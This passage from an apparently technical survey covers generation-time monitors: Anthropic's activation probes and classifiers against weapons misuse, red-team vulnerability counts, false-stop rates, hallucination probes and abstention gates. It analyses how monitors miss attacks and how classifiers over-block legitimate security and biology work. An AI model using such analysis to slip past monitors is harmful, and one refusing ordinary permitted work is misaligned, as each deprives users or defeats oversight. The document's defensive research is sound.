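The ordinary loss penalises the probe heavily for recognising that A's opening is harmless. The weighted loss hardly penalises this, because the opening gets less than 0.2% of the weight. In the last row, a single false alarm adds little to the ordinary loss because it is averaged over 120 tokens, although in live use it would end the answer. The weighted loss penalises it very heavily. The weighted loss is also high if the probe calls everything harmless. If it gave every token of A a logit of −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02.

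Kavumba and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the labels, using 16 sampled continuations for each prefix. The weighted loss doesn't require generating any extra text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Harmful answers got through most often when the probe was trained without smoothing or weighting, and least often when it was trained with both. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the alarm came after the harmful part of the answer, which they acknowledge may make the success rate look too low. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

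### How two scores become one verdict

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 0.3, slightly on the harmful side. If the classifier's logit is −5 instead, the result is −0.6, on the harmless side. Here each score counts according to its strength, whereas FreoStream's second model can overrule an alarm outright. The combination works better than either part because the two make different mistakes. On the attack data, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers.

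The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier as suspicious, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries. The classifier therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, the first of which is their own version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refused production traffic |
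|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic says the newer system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

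### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system classified real traffic without affecting what users saw.

The 0.05% flag rate includes correct alarms as well as false stops. Out of a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 400 of those were harmful, the false-stop rate would be about 0.01% and the precision (the share of flags that were correct) would be 80%. If none were harmful, the false-stop rate would be 0.05% and the precision zero. The flag rate is therefore effectively an upper limit on the false-stop rate in this traffic, but it can't be used to calculate precision. It is also an average across all users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens, so false stops could be negligible overall but common among biologists.

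Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop. That drop is measured from the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which came from a sample of conversations with a different model under different rules. Compared with the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old system, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one, though the figures come from different periods and small differences may mean little.

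Anthropic may also have counted every refusal as a mistake in an earlier announcement. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that false positives had fallen by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers and by a factor of two since Claude Opus 4, according to CyberScoop. Those factors roughly match the drops in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.038% and from 0.073% to 0.038%.

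### One vulnerability against thirteen

Cunningham and colleagues define a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one. The rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt was just over a quarter of the old system's.

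The difference could still be luck. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

This figure rises to about 15% if we also allow for chance in the old system's 13. The attempts are also not independent, since someone who finds a weak spot will try many variations on it, and this weakens the evidence further.

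The conditions also changed between the campaigns. The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the new one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. Some changes helped the attackers, who now received the retired questions and their marking schemes to practice with.

The evidence is stronger for the broader change of letting the classifier see the question. The three systems that do so had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the old system, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time, again assuming independence. But experts outside the reward programme found ways to get all the forbidden answers from the third system, using automated tools and much effort, so a low count among ordinary participants doesn't rule out success by the most capable attackers.

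### What a stopped answer looks like

When Claude stops a request, the developer gets a normal response, so software that only checks for errors won't detect the stop. Along with the policy category, the response now includes a short explanation that the developer can show to the user. In 2025, Anthropic sent no explanation and left the wording to developers.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the text of a stopped answer as incomplete and discard it. The customer still pays for the tokens written before the stop.

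Developers can have another Claude model take over. If the response is being streamed, the user has already seen the unfinished text, so it stays in place and the second model continues from it, with a marker where it takes over. Otherwise, the software discards the text and the second model answers from the beginning. CARE always deletes the text that set off the alarm, whereas Anthropic's software keeps it when streaming and relies on the second model being less capable or having its own safeguards.

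Once a conversation has moved to the second model, later requests go straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids trying and stopping the first model again at every turn.

The switch is automatic by default in the Claude apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what users of Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line, see when a classifier blocks a request. A notice explains that the model has changed, and a label shows that an Opus model wrote the answer. If a user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Requests for the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so they can block a request because of text the user didn't write.

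Switching to a weaker model makes a false stop less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, but it doesn't help much if the task needs the stronger model.

### Legitimate work that gets stopped

The 0.05% figure applies to CBRN weapons and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for a much wider range of work, including cybersecurity. SC Media reported that these use the same two-stage design, with a probe on the activations and a classifier that makes the final decision.

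Anthropic set the classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the model switched in under 5% of sessions. That limit is a hundred times the 0.05%, but the two can't be compared directly because a session can contain many queries. Neither figure separates answers stopped partway from requests blocked before the first word.

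Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to an older model. The work involved incident response, detection and basic forensics, according to longform.social. This is one person's first impression, but Anthropic's rules support the complaint. In July 2026, Anthropic listed incident response, log analysis and debugging as benign work that the classifiers aren't meant to block, and described any such blocks as probable false positives. It also acknowledged blocking a large fraction of requests that are slightly riskier but still mostly defensive.

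Some of the changes made matters worse for these users. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to close a reported gap in its cyber safeguards and warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company corrected this in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, switches to the weaker model over biology fell by about 85%, which mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

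That number suggests that at most about 15% of the first classifier's biology blocks were correct by the new rules, assuming that the new classifier still catches everything the first was right to catch and that the traffic is similar. The improvement took about two months from the model's release and relied on the method's main selling point, which is that Anthropic could change what the classifier blocks by editing text.

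Researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passes on requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology or drug development. Under Anthropic's rules, these stops are correct even when the person asking is developing a vaccine, because the same knowledge could help make a weapon. The false-stop rate in biology can therefore be low even when a large share of biologists are blocked.

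Anthropic's billing rules suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Customers pay for biology requests blocked before any output because, as of September 2026, Anthropic finds few false positives in that category. They don't pay for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and Anthropic still tells security users to expect high rates of switching.

Anthropic loosens the monitor for professionals whose identity and work it has checked. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October 2026, offers three levels of access with fewer blocks for work such as malware analysis. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, and a decision takes about seven working days. A similar programme for the life sciences covers Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

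## Abstaining in mid-answer: probes that detect invented facts

Anthropic's classifiers stop dangerous answers, but a monitor can also stop false ones. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, called hallucinations, such as a nonexistent court case or journal article. Their wording rarely reveals them, since a made-up date of birth looks just like a real one. A monitor therefore needs either outside evidence or some sign that the model doesn't know.

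Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find signs of invented facts in a model's activations while it writes (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

### Labels from web search

The researchers first needed long answers with every invented detail marked. They gave models thousands of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and asked for as many specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Details with either of the last two labels count as invented, including true ones that the search couldn't confirm.

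Obeso and colleagues label details of this kind because each one occupies definite tokens and a monitor can judge it as soon as it appears, whereas a whole claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. The drawback is that a sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty and still be wrong about what the senator did. The labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed to catch these errors.

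To check the labels, the researchers had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert known errors. The labelling procedure found 729 of 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the true details. It correctly labelled every error it examined, so the errors it missed were details that Claude never picked out for checking. Altered Wikipedia facts are probably easier to check than a model's own inventions. The same procedure labelled the test answers, so its mistakes affect the probes' scores as well as their training.

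### One high score is enough

The simpler probe is linear and estimates the probability p_i that each token i belongs to an invented detail. It works like Anthropic's probe but reads only one layer, near the end of the network.

The other version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable parameters, to the layers before the probe. Training these adapters changes the activations so that the probe can read them more easily.

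Each label covers a whole detail, but the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. Training therefore minimises

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ_i w_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens. The second runs over the labelled details s and uses only the highest score in each. The label y is 1 for an invented detail and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 10 inside a labelled detail and 1 elsewhere, because there are far more ordinary tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later from the highest score in each detail. Sharma and colleagues made a similar gradual change when they trained Anthropic's first output classifier.

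Suppose the three tokens of a detail score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| The detail is | Average loss over the tokens | Loss from the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| invented | 1.57 | 0.11 |
| true | 0.84 | 2.30 |

In the last column, one high score is enough for a low loss if the detail is invented, but gives a high loss if the detail is true. A monitor needs that penalty on true details if a single token can end the answer.

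### Comparing the probes with the model's own doubt

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with several measures of the writing model's uncertainty. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures whether the model would say the same thing again. For each detail in a long answer, the software goes back to the text just before it and samples ten continuations. GPT-4.1 groups those with the same meaning. If p(c) is the share of continuations in group c,

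semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

The result is 0 if all ten agree, 1.03 if they form groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if they all differ. Ordinary token entropy would also rise when the model merely splits probability between two wordings of the same fact.

These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
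| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probe with adapters caught 72% of the invented details in long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. The linear probe caught 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only some hallucinations, known as confabulations, where the model's answer varies arbitrarily. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, so the error goes undetected. Long answers probably cause false alarms too, since ten continuations can mention ten different true facts. Sampling ten continuations for every detail is also far too slow for live monitoring.

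Asking the model also works badly. Obeso and colleagues showed Llama models sentences from the models' own long answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination, and the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Theron's models also stayed confident at the step where they went wrong.

Probes don't always beat simpler measures. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. In the five largest, the probability that the model gave its own answer was a better guide than a linear probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, this probability had an AUC of 0.75 and the probe 0.67. The probe read only the start of the answer and had few training examples, but Obeso and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models. On trivia, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. On long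 answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 and token entropy 0.74. Probes are therefore most useful in long answers, where much of a model's uncertainty is about what to mention next and how to word it.

### Adapters also change the writing

The activations that a probe reads also determine the next token. A linear probe leaves them as they are, but adapters change them, and the model may then write differently. Obeso and colleagues measured this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama by having GPT-4.1 compare its answers with the original model's, and by testing it on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning:

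| Version | AUC on long answers | Wins against the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters without a penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters with a KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The penalty is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted model and those of the original. In the last row, it has the same weight as the probe's loss. It prevents nearly all the damage and lowers the AUC by only 0.004.

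The AUC of 0.90 for the 70-billion-parameter model comes from adapters with a different and much weaker penalty. In the smaller model, adapters with that weak penalty won only 34.4% of comparisons. An operator would therefore want a different version from the one that scored 0.90, although the smaller model's results suggest that a stronger penalty would reduce accuracy only slightly.

Some changes to the writing were welcome. In one example, the adapted model named the wrong football referee but immediately added that it couldn't confirm the name. These are isolated examples, though, and the researchers saw such changes only when they attached the probe to the last layer.

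### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Obeso and colleagues then let the probe interrupt the model. They tested this on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, using adapters trained with the KL penalty. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention such as "I don't know".

Without this gate, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the threshold at 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Per 100 questions, that comes to:

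| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 21.2 | 54.9 | 23.9 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 80.9 |

The gate removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Lowering the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing errors meaningfully currently means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

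Four out of five stops interrupted wrong answers, but mainly because most of the model's answers were wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and the gate had the same error rates, only about one stop in seven would interrupt a wrong answer.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a training reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1. The results in the table would score 21.2 − 54.9c points without the gate and 9.6 − 9.5c with it. The gate scores higher once c exceeds about 0.26, so on questions this hard it is worth using even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a right one does good.

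However, a gate can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 5.5% to 11.3%, so nearly nine in ten answers that passed the gate were still wrong.

### Why long answers are harder

A SimpleQA answer contains one fact. Suppose a longer answer contains 30 facts, all true, and the probe wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer gets through is

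0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

False alarms compound over repeated checks here too, but per fact rather than per token. On average, the software would stop the answer after nine true facts. For 90% of such answers to finish, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.35% per fact, and at that setting the probe would catch far fewer than 72% of the invented facts.

Thirty facts is not many for a long answer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted about 63 checkable claims per answer in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's responses to questions of the same kind. An answer with 63 true facts would have about a 0.1% chance of getting through the gate. False alarms tend to cluster in practice, so more answers would survive than these figures suggest. But a gate that discards a whole answer over one doubtful detail is still a poor fit for long answers.

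### Ending the answer where the knowledge ends

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant about three requirements when the assistant's reference material covers only two. The best answer explains those two and says that information on the third is missing. Abstaining entirely would withhold both useful parts, and the student could lose a place because of an invented figure for the third.

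*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains models to give partial answers without a monitor. The untuned model first answers a question, and software splits the answer into short statements or steps. A larger model compares these with a reference solution. In mathematics, medicine and programming, where later steps build on earlier ones, the software replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". In biographies, it removes only the false statements. The model then trains on the shortened answers.

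When a 70-billion-parameter Llama was trained in this way on all four subjects, 87% of its statements were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But its answers contained only 25% of the correct statements that a full answer needed. According to the paper's abstract, this is 53% of what ordinary training achieves, which implies about 47% for the ordinary model. So for every 100 statements needed, the ordinary model gave roughly 47 correct statements and 45 wrong ones, while the HALT model gave 25 correct and 4 wrong.

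HALT therefore loses nearly half of the correct content, much like the SimpleQA gate, but it removes more of the errors. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and HALT was trained and tested on the same four collections. HALT's level of caution is set during training, so an operator who wants a different balance must train another model, whereas a probe's threshold can be changed at any time.

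A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful steps and marks them as uncertain. Correctness improved about as much as in the standard version when the marked steps were left out, and the answers were about as complete as after ordinary training when those steps were included. A programmer who can test a doubtful line of code would probably find this more useful than an answer that breaks off.

Training seems necessary because models don't reliably act on signs of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question has no answer but still answer it.

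### Searching instead of stopping

The model's uncertainty can also trigger a search. FLARE, a method from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and searches for documents if any token in the draft has a low probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that FLARE builds the search query from this draft. A false alarm then causes an unnecessary search, but the model can still answer.

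Such a search can come too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, had experts examine 100 examples. In 33% of them, an older method called DRAGIN searched only after the model had begun to write something false. Their own method, ETC, looks for sudden changes in the entropy H of the next-token probabilities:

change in trend = H_{t+2} − 2H_{t+1} + H_t

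ETC measures how much each change in entropy differs from the one before. Entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 give 0.8, because the second rise is 0.8 larger than the first, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.2 gives 0. ETC smooths these values and searches when a smoothed value is large enough. This reduced late searches to 22%. On questions that require combining several facts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 17.4% of the time without searching, 21.2% with DRAGIN and 35.2% with ETC.

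Li and colleagues also call 95% of DRAGIN's searches redundant, compared with 79% of ETC's. They define a search as redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it. But their models got only 15% to 17% of these questions right without searching, so the figures probably include many searches that didn't help.

All these triggers depend on the model's own uncertainty, so they can miss errors it makes confidently. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which DRAGIN found little uncertainty in a film director's name that the model had invented, but a lot in the "II" of a title copied from the question. QuCo-RAG instead uses an index of about 4 trillion tokens of training text. After each sentence, a small model extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects. If the names in a pair never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the index, the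 software searches for documents and the main model rewrites the sentence. The software also searches before the answer begins if the question contains rare names.

This raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points over the best competing method on two collections of multi-step questions. It also worked with models whose training data is secret, because large training collections overlap. But two names can appear together even when the claim about them is false, and the index doesn't cover recent events. It can also miss a real connection if the text uses another name, such as "NYC" for New York City.

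Needless searches can evidently make a long answer worse by bringing in irrelevant documents, although Min and colleagues argue that such searches do little harm beyond a short delay. In their own test on longer answers, a measure of overlap with reference answers was 21.9 without any search, 28.9 with QuCo-RAG, which searched 1.7 times per answer, and 19.1 with FLARE, which searched 4.5 times.

One problem with letting the model decide whether to search is that its decision can depend partly on how the question is worded. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions that they couldn't answer from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a hint such as a recent year, but on only 77% to 82% of the others.

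### Correcting the text

Roy and colleagues tried to correct invented facts by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with truth. They tested this on all seven of their models at six strengths, and it didn't correct a single wrong answer. A broader intervention might do better, since they changed only one layer at one position, but a direction that helps detect errors doesn't necessarily lead to the right fact.

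Rewriting doubtful claims works better than deleting them. In a test on finished answers, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept 62.0% of the claims when it deleted every doubtful one, and 79.3% when it first tried to rewrite the doubtful ones from the source documents.

Prasad and colleagues detect invented facts while the model is writing. One probe finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is invented. If that probability exceeds 0.7, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. The model produces 32 responses, and two further probes help choose the best. The software inserts the chosen response into the answer, and the model continues from there. The researchers also trained the model on this task, with the probes' scores as part of the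 reward.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The monitor caught 56% of the invented claims, and 85% of its alarms were correct. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims and properly retracted 36%. These repairs account for only 13 of the 58 points. Another 10 come from the trained model inventing less in the first place, and the remaining 35 come from it making fewer mistakes after a correction appears in its answer. CARE's self-criticisms also stay in the text and influence what follows.

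With the corrections, answers contained about 59 checkable claims on average, compared with 64 from the original model. The loss is much smaller than with the SimpleQA gate or HALT, but the system also leaves more errors in place. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the training data and graded the results, so the grading would not reveal any systematic mistakes in its judgement. In rare cases, repeated corrections also made the rest of the answer incoherent.

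## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine of the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who judges | What the judge reads | What the verdict can do | How often it checks | Text already shown | Main measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Reward model | Prefix plus each candidate token | Reweight the next token | Every token | Stays | 1.9 times the writing time |
| PICARD | Parser | Query so far | Reject a token | Every token | None until the query is finished | 0.6 seconds more per query |
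| RAIN | Writing model | Its own drafts | Rewind a draft | Every draft | Stays | About 4 times the writing time |
| CARE | Guard model | Prompt and answer | Delete the last 40 tokens | Every 20 tokens | Stays | Average wait of 57 tokens |
| Reset token | Writing model | Its own context | Discard the whole answer | Any token | Withdrawn | About 1 second more wait on harmful prompts |
| SCM | Guard model | Prompt and answer | Stop | Every token | Stays | 2.3% of harmless answers stopped |
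| HaloGuard 2.0 | Guard model | Prompt and answer | Stop, if the application allows it | Every token | Stays | 14.3% of harmless test answers flagged |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | Probe, then text classifier | Activations, then prompt and answer | Stop | Continuously; the classifier only after an alarm | Stays if streamed | 0.05% of queries flagged, rightly or wrongly |
| Probe for invented facts | Probe | Activations | Replace the answer with "I don't know" | Every token | Withdrawn | 55% of right answers lost |

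The last column mixes seconds, tokens and lost answers, so it can't be used to find the method with the smallest downside. It does show that the type of downside depends on what the monitor can do. Methods that adjust or rewrite text mostly take extra time, while those that end an answer leave some users without one.

### Is there more in the activations than in the text?

Probes add almost no computation. They read a model's activations, which the model computes from the text and its own weights (the parameters it learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore feed the text back in and get the same activations. This means the more ambitious claim for probes, that activations contain evidence no reader of the text could find, is strictly speaking false. In practice, what matters is whether the weights of the model that wrote the answer are more useful for judging it than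 another model's.

Anthropic's results suggest that probes and text classifiers might miss different attacks, because the probe tested by Cunningham and colleagues agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other. Such a difference makes a probe valuable to run alongside a text classifier. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones.

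The probes for invented facts, by contrast, worked almost as well on other models' answers. Obeso and colleagues tested probes from five models on one another's answers, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. The probe's model had to reread each answer, so the probe had no access to the activations of the model that wrote it. Probes on larger models also did better on every model's answers, which suggests that a probe works better on a model that has learned more facts, regardless of which model wrote the answer.

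Both findings can hold because Obeso and colleagues varied the model whose answers the probe scored, while Cunningham and colleagues varied the kind of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues' text classifiers were both retrained language models, but their probe applied one linear formula to the activations of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. Monitors built so differently should make different mistakes even when neither has special access. None of the attack campaigns in the paper targeted Sonnet 4, so the probe may have been applied to other models' answers in this test too. An average such as AUC also doesn't show which answers a probe gets wrong, so a probe on another model can score almost as well as one on the model that wrote the answers and still fail on different cases.

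Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for private knowledge more directly. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model would answer correctly. The probes read either the target's own activations or another model's, and each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served in turn as the target. Over all questions, probes that read the target's own activations had no consistent advantage.

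But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detects that Llama will fail is usually right about Qwen too. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that just one model got right. All the probes did much worse on the factual questions in this group, but the target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%. They still had no advantage on the mathematical questions.

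This makes sense if the private information is what a model happens to remember. A hard integral is hard for every model of similar size, but one model may have learned a film director's name that another has not. Harm should be more like mathematics, since instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whichever model wrote them. A safety monitor that reads the writing model's own activations therefore probably needs little extra compute and adds a useful second opinion, but provides little evidence that another model couldn't.

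A probe's advantage also depends on the strength of the text-based classifier it is compared with. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, activations predicted which answers were correct with an AUC 0.118 higher than that of a simple classifier based on word frequencies. But a fine-tuned language model given the same text did about as well as the activations when the test compared answers from different questions.

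*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much activations added when the competitor already had everything available outside the network, including the prompt, the full text, token probabilities and repeated samples. When models had to recall the codes of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, activations raised the AUC by 0.004 or less. For one model, there was little room for improvement because the code it named was enough to reach an AUC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's activations added 0.039, even though the competitor had the whole response. Activations may add more in a live monitor, which has no time for repeated samples.

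### What each kind of power costs

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of 1,000 harmless answers, each 1,000 tokens long. If the alarm ends the answer, halfway through on average, ten users lose about 500 tokens each, perhaps including the only part they needed. If it triggers a 40-token rollback instead, those ten users wait less than a second longer at 50 tokens per second, but all 1,000 users wait 0.8 seconds for the buffer to fill. Constant reweighting has no alarms, but it can change the wording of all 1,000 answers.

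That change can be small, as with ARGS in the tests by Hu and colleagues, or it can ruin the answer, as with contrastive decoding at full strength. Reweighting is best suited to qualities of the whole answer, such as a polite tone, where no single passage is the problem.

Rollback is the obvious choice for a single bad sentence, such as an insult in an otherwise good letter, because it keeps the rest of the letter. It works only if the monitor raises the alarm while the sentence is still in the buffer.

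A dangerous procedure calls for a stop, because every rewrite is another chance to get past the guard. Suppose the model keeps producing harmful drafts and the guard misses 5% of them. With one draft and a stop, the risk is 5%. With the first draft and five rewrites, as CARE allows, it is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

This case is pessimistic because CARE's self-criticism usually makes the next draft safer and a guard's misses are not independent. But people who want such a procedure will look for prompts that produce the pessimistic case.

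An uncertain fact rarely justifies rolling back or stopping. Sampling again may only replace one guess with another, and stopping loses the rest of the answer, so it is usually better to search for the fact, correct it or mark it as doubtful. Abstaining makes sense when the doubtful fact is the entire answer, as with a date of birth, or when everything that follows depends on it.

Stopping a model is more complicated when it is carrying out a task than when it is writing prose. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in 340 simulated laboratory episodes. The provider's safety filter ended at least one of the model's turns in 42 of them. All 42 came from two tasks, and one of these could lead to mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas, so many of the stops may have been right. But even a justified stop can leave a robot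 halfway through a job, for example still holding a bottle.

### How users react

No one seems to have published measurements of how people react when a chatbot breaks off an answer or withdraws text they have already read. The closest research is on refusals, where the user never gets the beginning of an answer.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of refusing and found that the kind of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If this carries over to interruptions, the message that follows a stop could matter a great deal to users. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The same method could measure reactions to interruptions if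 some of the answers broke off partway.

Other evidence consists of complaints and arguments. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself hurt someone who has turned to a chatbot for emotional support. It quotes users who found refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling", but it is a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task but doesn't say how many.

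The lack of measurements makes it hard to choose between designs. A developer can calculate that a 40-token buffer delays the text by 0.8 seconds, but not whether users would rather wait that long every time or occasionally see a paragraph disappear.

### Why most stops can be wrong

When one answer in 100 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harm and wrongly stops 1% of the rest is right in about half of its stops. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the same monitor stops 90 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000. The share of its stops that are correct is then

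90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Catching more of the harmful answers would barely raise the share of the monitor's stops that are correct. Even if it caught all of them, only 9% of its stops would be correct. For half to be correct, it would have to stop at most about 0.09% of harmless answers.

A benchmark can hide this completely. If half the test answers are harmful, the same monitor has an F1 of 0.94, but on the 100,000 answers above it has an F1 of 0.15. The formula shows why:

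F1 = 2 × correct stops / (2 × correct stops + false stops + missed harm)

F1 doesn't count the harmless answers that a monitor lets finish. If a test includes few harmless answers, the monitor has few chances to stop one by mistake, and F1 doesn't account for how many more chances it would have in use.

The detailed results for HaloGuard 2.0 illustrate this. Lenin and colleagues used the same thresholds on every benchmark. The last two columns below follow from the error rates they report:

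| Benchmark | Harmful answers | F1 | Harmless answers stopped | Stops that were correct | Same, if 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 83.5 | 27.0% | 76% | 0.3% |
| XSTest answers | 17.5% | 85.4 | 5.4% | 78% | 1.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 71.9 | 4.9% | 74% | 1.4% |

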